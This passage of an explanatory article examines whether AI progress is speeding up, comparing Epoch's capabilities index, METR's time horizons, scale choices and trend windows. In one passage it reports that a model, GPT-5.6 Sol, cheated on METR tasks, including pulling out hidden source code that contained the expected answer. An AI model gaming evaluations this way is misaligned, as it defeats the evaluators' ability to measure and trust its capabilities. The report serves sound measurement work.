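# Is AI progress slowing or accelerating? Trend lines, reference classes and why observers disagree

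## The dispute and the terms it turns on

AI progress is the growth over time in what artificial intelligence systems can do, such as which questions they answer correctly, what programs they write and how long a job they finish without help. Companies, universities and independent institutes publish many measurements of it, and the people who study these measurements most closely disagree about whether progress is speeding up, holding steady or slowing down. Loose definitions explain only part of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The paper found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different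 conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

One index is enough to show how this happens. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, combines results from nearly 40 tests into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's o1-mini holds the record in September 2024 with 136.6 points, GPT-5 in August 2025 with 150.0, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with 162.5. Both steps work out at about 15 points a year. Models of the older type, from GPT-4 in March 2023 onwards, had gained about 6 points a year. (An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the old pace at about 8 and the change at April 2024, so the size of the contrast depends on where one cuts.)

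Observers can disagree about whether AI progress has accelerated and both be right, because they compare different periods. Progress was faster over the last two years than before them, but no faster in the second of those years than in the first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says of the same graph in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that the growth rate is itself increasing. That is true of 2023 to mid-2026 as a whole, but Epoch fits a straight line to the period since September 2024.

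The newest score makes the claim that nothing has sped up since 2024 a little weaker than it was in the summer, but one model can't overturn it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. Epoch's straight line, extended to that week, is at about 168, with a 90% prediction interval that reaches about 174. Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point", and Epoch had also just changed its scoring method, which moved scores by about a point on average.

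### Level, rate and change of rate

Level is how capable systems are at a given date. Rate is how fast the level rises. Change of rate is whether the rise is itself getting faster (acceleration) or slower (slowdown). Here are three invented series, all of which begin at 100 and reach 145 three years later:

| Series | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Gain in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
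| Steady | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 | 15, 15, 15 |
| Accelerating | 100 | 110 | 125 | 145 | 10, 15, 20 |
| Slowing | 100 | 120 | 135 | 145 | 20, 15, 10 |

All three rows have the same final level and average rate. They differ only in their yearly gains, which are noisy in real data.

The word "slowing" covers at least three claims. One is that AI is less capable than people had hoped, even if the rate of progress hasn't changed. GPT-5 is the standard example. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the year's evidence for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin notes that the model was right on the existing trend, though the public considered it a flop.

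Sometimes "slowing" means a lower rate than in some earlier period. For example, Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth has slowed, but it is unclear whether it is still slowing. Epoch sees some signs of further slowing, which aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

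Sometimes "slowing" means a rate that keeps falling, as on the later part of an S-curve. An S-curve (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve) grows almost exponentially at first, so a good fit to early data doesn't settle whether growth will level off. After the inflection point, the rate falls but the level still rises, so new records continue even as progress slows.

A one-time jump can also look like acceleration. Wiblin reports that on Anthropic's internal version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview brought about six months of progress in three, and that progress returned to the old pace with its successor two months later. He attributes the jump to Anthropic training a much larger model from scratch, earlier than past practice would suggest, which raises the level once. He stresses that he has only two data points. A trend break is a date at which a fitted trend changes its slope, its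 level or both, and Mythos may be a break in level alone.

When a quantity grows by multiplication, people usually state its growth rate as a doubling time, the time it would take to double at its current rate. A constant doubling time means exponential growth, in which the absolute gain gets larger every year but the percentage rate stays the same. Exponential growth is therefore not accelerating in percentage terms, although many writers use "exponential" and "accelerating" interchangeably.

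The dispute is about how fast AI is improving, whether that rate has changed, and whether it will change. Evidence about one of these questions is often poor evidence about the others.

### What researchers measure, and what developers spend

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming jobs that an automatic test can check. Researchers give the same benchmark to many models to compare them. A benchmark has reached saturation when the best models score so near the maximum that further improvement no longer shows. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon instead of a percentage. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The chance of success varies among tasks of that length. By METR's rule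 of thumb, as Wiblin relays it, models always finish about a third of them, sometimes finish another third and never finish the rest. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, counts eight doublings of the time horizon from GPT-4 to a reading of 17 hours in spring 2026, after which METR said that its methods, too, could no longer measure the best models accurately.

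A frontier model is one of the best-performing models available at a given date. Trend lines usually include only the record-holders. In Epoch's data since September 2024, these are 13 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Developers use stronger models internally before releasing them, so a trend can look different depending on whether "available" includes unreleased models.

In AI, "compute" means processing power and the hardware that supplies it. Training compute is the computation that a developer uses once, to make a model. A language model is an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, computers adjust the parameters until the model predicts text well. Further rounds of adjustment, called post-training, then build particular skills. Performance rises with training compute in fairly regular patterns, which researchers call scaling laws. These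 are the main reason to forecast AI progress from the construction of data centres.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses each time someone runs it. A model that works longer on a question will often answer it better, so a developer can get the same gain in score from a larger training run or from more inference compute, which the operator has to pay for with every answer. In January 2026 Wiblin thought that more than half of the gains of 2025 might have come from inference compute, and he saw this as a reason to expect trouble. By July he had retracted much of this.

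A reasoning model is one trained by reinforcement learning to work through long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The label covers several changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months, so a trend break at that date can't show which of them caused it.

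Financial figures are a second kind of evidence. Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. A run rate is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. Wiblin's run rate of $47 billion for Anthropic in May 2026 means that the company earned about $3.9 billion in a month, not that it had earned $47 billion over a year.

### Forecasting from the case and from its neighbours

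Suppose a couple wants to know when their new kitchen will be ready. Their builder estimates ten weeks: two to strip out the old one, three for pipes and wiring, two for plaster and three for the units. This is the inside view, a forecast from a model of how this particular project works. The couple could also ask twelve neighbours who have had the same job done. Suppose three of them had a working kitchen within ten weeks and the median wait was fifteen weeks. A forecast based on this record is the outside view. The twelve kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison with the new one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class, so the base rate of finishing within ten weeks is three in twelve, or 25%.

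An outside view forecasts from the record of similar cases. A couple planning a new kitchen, for example, could look at how long their neighbours' kitchens took. That record includes delays that nobody schedules, such as a damp wall or a late delivery, but it doesn't account for the couple's own builder, who may be unusually good. If they ask only the neighbours who hired him, they may have just two kitchens to compare. Forecasting AI progress this way is harder because people disagree about which cases are similar. Electricity, earlier computing trends and earlier periods of enthusiasm about AI would all give different base rates. An inside view, which forecasts from the details of the case itself, needs a model of how chips, algorithms and research labour combine, and that labour may soon include AI systems.

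### How opinion has swung since late 2024

- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases the first reasoning models.
- November 2024: Press reports describe shrinking gains from larger training runs, and talk of a "wall" spreads.
- April 2025: The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid acceleration.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5, to wide disappointment.
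- October 2025: The programmer Andrej Karpathy calls AI agents (models that carry out multi-step jobs on their own) "slop" and expects another decade of work on them.
- 24 November 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5.
- December 2025: Karpathy reverses himself and writes that he has "never felt this much behind as a programmer".
- January 2026: Wiblin explains why forecasts of AGI have lengthened, just as the mood turns again.
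- March 2026: Paul Christiano, an AI researcher in the US government writing in a personal capacity, calls timelines of one to four years consistent with existing trends.
- 16 April 2026: Epoch AI reports acceleration on three of four measures.
- 3 July 2026: Wiblin says that the year's evidence has brought his own expected date for AGI forward by about a year.
- 9 November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 sets its record above Epoch's trend line.
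- 1 December 2026: Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next frontier model to January.

Most of these swings were changes in mood. Epoch's index appears to continue along the same trend line from August 2025, when observers were gloomy, to December, when they were excited.

### Who claims what

Epoch AI's position falls between the camps. Its April report found a trend break when reasoning models arrived, with progress roughly two to three times as fast afterwards on the ECI, METR's time horizon and a composite of mathematics tests. A fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch adds that the other three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated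 their training.

METR goes further in its investigation of Anthropic, which the blogger Zvi summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors). METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. The estimate relies on unreleased models. Zvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could still argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise advanced at an unchanged rate. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings, so outsiders can't check the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for what happens next.

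Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the code the company merges and helps build later versions of Claude. Anthropic is best placed to know this, but it also has a commercial interest in saying so. The AI Futures Project makes the boldest forecast, which is that AI systems will take over AI research and progress will then accelerate sharply.

The sceptics make different claims. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam accepts that the capabilities are impressive but objects that, in data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart or *AI 2027* would imply. He adds that at 80% success, OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either projection. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that recent gains have needed very fast growth in compute, for inference as well as training, and that this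 growth can't continue for long. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that language models lack a dependable model of the world and that enlarging them brings diminishing returns. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), mostly argue that organisations are slow to absorb any new technology, which is compatible with every point on Epoch's line.

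Some recent tests support the sceptics' view of how capable models are now. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that six models had attempted 11 realistic tasks from Epoch's own work, from graphics to short research articles, and could not yet replace its staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Zvi, in *AI #197*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful. These findings don't show how fast models are improving, because a model can fall short of an employee every month and still be closing the gap quickly.

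### The choices that separate the readers

1. The scale on which to measure: points, percentages correct, or the length of a task.
2. The date at which the trend starts, and the curve to fit through it.
3. Whether to count raw capability, or capability for a given amount of compute and money.
4. Which tasks count, and how far results in programming and mathematics carry over to messier work.
5. The reference class, and how to compute a base rate from it.
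6. Which episodes in the history of technology resemble this one.
7. How much investment and revenue reveal about capability.
8. Whether AI systems that do AI research will bend the trend, or run short of compute first.
9. How much trust each forecaster's method and past record deserve.

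## How the scale of measurement changes the verdict

The choice of scale can reverse the verdict even when the models and test results are the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated 50% time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The table compares the pace of progress over the 23 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the pace over the next nine months.

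| Scale | GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gain per month, 23 months | Gain per month, next 9 months | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 3.5 | 60 | 320 | 2.5 | 28.9 | 12 times as fast |
| Doublings since GPT-4 | 0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 1.5 times as fast |
| Success on 4-minute tasks | 47% | 91% | 98% | 1.9 points | 0.7 points | 62% slower |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 3% | 23% | 56% | 0.9 points | 3.7 points | 4 times as fast |

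The success rates are illustrative. They assume that the chance of success follows a logistic curve and that each doubling of a model's horizon adds 0.6, an invented but plausible slope, to the curve's input. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 15 times as long as a four-minute task, which is 3.9 doublings. Multiplying 3.9 by 0.6 gives 2.3, which the logistic curve converts to a 91% chance of success.

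The models rank in the same order in all four rows. Progress on four-minute tasks slows because a model that already completes 91% of them has little left to gain, while on four-hour tasks the same models are only reaching the steep part of the curve.

The 1.5-fold speed-up in doublings is less certain than it looks. At the earlier pace, Claude Opus 4.5 would have reached a time horizon of about 182 minutes, which is within METR's confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes for the model.

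### Why a rescaling can flip the sign

Let f be capability over time on one scale, and let g be an increasing function that converts this scale into another. Acceleration is the second derivative. By the chain rule,

(g∘f)″ = g″(f)·(f′)² + g′(f)·f″

The term g′(f)·f″ is the old acceleration in new units, and it keeps its sign because g is increasing. The term g″(f)·(f′)² comes from the curvature of g. If g flattens out towards the top, g″ is negative there, and this term reduces the acceleration in proportion to the square of the speed. When it is larger in size than the first term, a curve that accelerates on the old scale slows down on the new one. Only a straight-line conversion, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, has g″ = 0 everywhere and can never change the sign of the acceleration.

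If the side of a square lawn grows by one metre a year, growth is steady when measured by side length, accelerating when measured by area, and slowing when measured by percentage change in area. The area goes 1, 4, 9, 16 square metres, so the yearly gain rises from 3 to 5 to 7, while the yearly growth factor falls from 4 to 2.25 to about 1.8. If f is the area t² and g is the square root, the terms in the formula are −1/t and +1/t, which cancel.

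For a logarithm, the rule becomes (ln f)″ = f″/f − (f′/f)². This is zero for an exponential, whose graph is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions from METR's data partly because they fit curves on different scales. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the raw horizons. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. Squared errors in minutes give almost all the weight to the newest models, because their horizons are the longest. Missing a three-hour horizon by 20% adds far more to the total than missing GPT-4's by a factor of three. On this measure the S-curve fits much better than METR's exponential (a mean squared error of 27 against 340), though Ge and colleagues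 concede that the comparison isn't strictly fair, because the two curves minimise different errors.

An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's readings at the time were 94 minutes for a model released in April 2025 and 109 for one released in July, so this curve tops out near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the paper's data, scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, so the curve failed almost at once. Ge and his co-authors offered no rigorous forecast of their own. They meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that fragility is real.

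Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that describing AI as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" requires an interval scale, on which every unit of improvement is the same size, like the degrees on a thermometer. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmark scores may be only ordinal, showing which model is better but not by how much. For example, any success at making a scientific breakthrough would be transformative, and a higher success rate would matter much less.

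### How METR turns human hours into a score

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) with 170 tasks, and the January 2026 version has 228. Calculating the estimate takes five steps.

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. They come in about 80 families of similar tasks and take people anything from one second to more than 20 hours.
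2. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. Where nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.
3. The model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, with software tools. Each attempt passes or fails.
4. A logistic regression relates the model's success to the human time.
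5. METR plots the resulting horizons on a logarithmic axis against release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The regression in step 4, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets it out, is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, which is why h is called the 50% time horizon. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n so that large families don't dominate. For the confidence interval, METR redraws families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve to each draw.

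The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it, which is usually several times shorter. The people doing the tasks start without the background an employee would have, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers. A two-hour task may therefore take someone who knows the project much less time.

Oddly, a model's measured time horizon can fall when its results on easy tasks improve. Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR put at about 12 hours in early 2026, occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When METR changed all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep logistic curve implies almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and the shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer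 task length. METR's other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

Noise in the human times biases the results in the same direction. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings lie within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

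METR also found that, until March 2026, an extra term mistakenly included in the regression had made the curves too shallow. Removing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left those of the other two models unchanged, the speed-up in doublings would shrink from 1.5-fold to 1.3-fold.

The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because this removes a handful of optimisation problems at which the model excels. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

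### How Epoch puts different tests on one scale

Few models have taken all the same tests, and a test that separated the models of 2020 is useless for those of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the version behind the index:

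score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope, which is low when its questions vary widely in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer adjusts the capabilities and difficulties until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same benchmark can be compared through other models that took both of their benchmarks.

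The scores alone don't fix the scale, because predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. The published index uses more familiar anchors. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its mathematics index, to make it comparable with the ECI. A point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models and doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tasks, hours or dollars.

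A deeper ambiguity remains. Let A = e^C and B = e^D. The formula then becomes

score = A^a / (A^a + B^a)

which predicts exactly the same scores as before. Frontier capability in the paper grows by about 0.55 units a year on the C scale, which is a straight line. On the A scale the same models grow by 73% a year, which is an exponential. No benchmark result could favour one scale over the other, so the index shows steady or accelerating progress partly because Epoch chose the C scale.

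Ho and colleagues give the units some meaning by relating them to METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models for which they had both numbers and tested it on the rest. The result was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The line accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks generally do worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, whose capability in the paper is 1.60, and 181 minutes for GPT-5, whose capability is 2.65. METR's January values are 3.5 and 214 minutes.

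Because the formula contains an exponential, equal steps on the index multiply the horizon by equal factors. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies it by 7.6, for a doubling time of about four months, which matches the paper's footnote but not the five months given in its main text. So a straight line on Epoch's chart and exponential growth on METR's are roughly the same finding in different units.

The conversion is risky outside the range of the data it is based on. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 0.84 units in the paper and 20 points on the published index, so one unit equals about 24 points. The 174 points that Bogaart and colleagues report for Claude Fable 5.2 would then correspond to about 125 hours, or three working weeks. No model in the original comparison had a horizon as long as one working day.

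### Saturation and the appearance of leaps

ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar puzzle environments to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, introduced it in a March 2026 paper that reported a best model score of 0.5%, while people could solve every environment. In July the foundation measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. Results also depend on the harness, the software through which a model receives the puzzles and makes its moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on 3 September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features. With the more generous harness, the test went from launch to saturation in under six months.

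Whether even this short series accelerates depends on the scale. On the standard harness, the score rose by about 7 percentage points a month until July and then by about 24. If we treat the score as a success rate, the odds (the ratio of success to failure) multiplied by about 3.0 a month until July and by 2.7 afterwards. That growth rate is close to steady, and Epoch's formula uses the logarithm of the odds.

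Suppose a model's capability rises by one unit every six months on a test with a slope of 1. Starting four units below the test's difficulty, it scores 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98%. Hardly anything seems to happen for the first year. The score then rises from 12% to 88% in two years, after which progress appears to stall. Researchers replace the test with a harder one, on which the same model scores 2%, and the sequence starts again. Someone who follows the headlines sees sudden leaps separated by stalls, although capability has risen steadily.

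For this reason, Ho and colleagues warn that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession doesn't necessarily mean progress is accelerating, because the new tests may be close to the old ones in difficulty. Their index combines the tests, but it is least reliable at the top, where hardly any model scores well on the newest benchmarks and the fit tends to overestimate how hard those benchmarks are.

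Saturation also limits forecasting. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2035, because nobody has yet built tests hard enough for them. But forecasters can extend the axis of METR's chart to one month, whether or not a test task of that length exists.

### Where METR's own measure runs out

METR still needs long tasks to measure long horizons. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated". Since May, METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

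Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June showed how unreliable the method can be near this limit. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five working years). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is over four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considers none of these figures robust.

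METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. That was sensible for a safety assessment, but if researchers use the trend to judge which measurements are believable, those measurements no longer test the trend independently.

METR has since built a longer suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the new tasks take people much longer than the old ones and that some are open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that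 GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have horizons of about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, exponential growth continued beyond the range of the old suite. But the difference between 12 hours on the old suite and a week on the new one reflects the change of tasks as well as progress.

### Which scale to trust

The best argument for a logarithmic scale is that it fits the data. METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Errors in human timings are also proportional to the length of the task. A timing is as likely to be off by a factor of three for a ten-minute task as for a ten-hour one, and a logarithmic scale shows both errors as the same size. And an extra hour is a large improvement for a model that manages one hour but a tiny one for a model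 that manages a hundred. Transformer's critical piece *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

A straight line on a logarithmic chart is a good reason to extend the trend a little, but it is only weak evidence that every doubling in task length requires the same gain in capability. Going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks may require little that a model lacks, or it may require a new ability, such as noticing on the ninth day a mistake made on the second.

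Epoch's index has the advantage of not depending on one set of tasks or on human timings. Frontier scores rise roughly in a straight line over time, although the calculation uses neither dates nor computing power. But the index reduces everything to one number. Claude models, for example, do better than their index scores predict on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models show the reverse. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would also double its weight without adding any information.

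One of the most important claims in the dispute now depends on the index. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and Zvi reports that this was measured in ECI points. The speed-up would be the same if progress were measured in doublings of the time horizon, as long as the conversion formula still holds. Measured in minutes, it would be far larger, and on a saturating benchmark it could disappear.

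Naam would set both charts aside and measure success at real work, because tests that a machine can mark favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports data of this kind. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. These figures are closer to what employers care about, but the verdict still depends on the scale. Success on the longer tasks rose slightly less in percentage points (22 against 23) but more in proportion (2.7-fold against twofold).

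An economic scale is the right one for questions about jobs or the pace of research, but it is a poor guide to how fast the underlying models are improving, although money seems to offer a real interval scale because every dollar is worth the same as the next. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. Such answers measure how useful the agents are to particular people at present prices, and usefulness can jump when a small gain in reliability makes checking unnecessary.

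The logarithm of METR's time horizon is the most trustworthy scale for forecasts a few doublings ahead, provided that the test suite contains enough tasks of the relevant length. Epoch's index is better for comparing models that are years apart. A claim of acceleration is strongest when it holds on several scales that can't simply be converted into one another. Epoch's index and METR's logarithmic horizon count as little more than one such scale, because each largely predicts the other. Dates avoid this problem, because the month in which a model first completes a given job, or the time one company takes to match another's result, is the same on every scale.

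## Choosing the start date and the curve

Alongside its January estimates, METR (2026) published three doubling times for the 50% time horizon: 196 days in the data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With a doubling time of d days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. The table applies each pace to Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR put at 320 minutes in November 2025.

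| Start of the data | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in November 2027 | Horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | about 70 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | about 255 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 1,600 hours | February 2027 |

The forecasts for November 2027 range from under two working weeks to nearly ten working months, depending only on how much past data the analyst kept. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made the same kind of extrapolation from earlier data and forecast month-long tasks by the end of 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, or by the end of 2029 if it doubled every seven. The slow line in the table reaches month-long tasks about a year and a half before the post's slow forecast because Claude Opus 4.5 was already well above the long-run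 trend. The post also found that requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the fast forecast by only a few months but the slow one by about a year, since the same gap takes longer to close at a slower pace.

### Where the fast window gets its speed

Much of the difference between 131 and 89 days comes from a flat stretch between March 2023 and May 2024. METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 3.6 for the November 2023 version, and about 5 for GPT-4o, from May 2024. At that pace the horizon would have taken more than two years to double. By November 2025 it had reached 320 minutes, which is six doublings in 18 months, or one every 93 days. Starting the trend in January 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out most of the flat stretch, which shortens the estimated doubling time.

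Gains on shorter tasks may also have been easier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated METR's results for 26 models without assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. For tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, difficulty hardly rose with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed most of that easy range early in the window that starts in 2024. From GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (5 to 60 minutes), the horizon doubled every 80 days, and from there to Claude Opus 4.5 it doubled every 113 days. Three models with wide confidence intervals can't establish a slowdown, but they are a reason to expect doublings to take more than 89 days on longer tasks.

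Later estimates are closer to the 113-day figure. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart before November 2026. Faisal relays a figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year) for the longer suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced that month.

We can roughly test the table against GPT-6 Astra, which came out 283 days after Claude Opus 4.5. For that date, the three paces give horizons of about 14, 24 and 49 hours. The reported horizon is about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, which falls between the two faster forecasts. The report is second-hand and the tasks have changed, so this is decent evidence against the 196-day pace but doesn't help us choose between the other two.

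*METR Time Horizons* also estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, but predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then take up too large a share of compute spending to keep growing as fast. The 2026 measurements show no such slowdown so far.

The choice of window affects the doubling time far more than errors in the human timings do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treated those timings as uncertain instead of exact, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, but it would shift every point on a logarithmic chart equally, so the slope would stay the same.

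An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR's strongest testers did its hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true pace would be faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this. The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR changed its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the trend since 2024.

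### Epoch's contest between eight curves

An analyst who picks a time window by eye can start it wherever the trend suits their argument. Epoch AI tried to avoid this in its April 2026 study by judging curves on their forecasts. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML V2, the coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

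| Curve | Score y after t years | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a new slope, or both |
| Broken line | A straight line with at most one break | No more than one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
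| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
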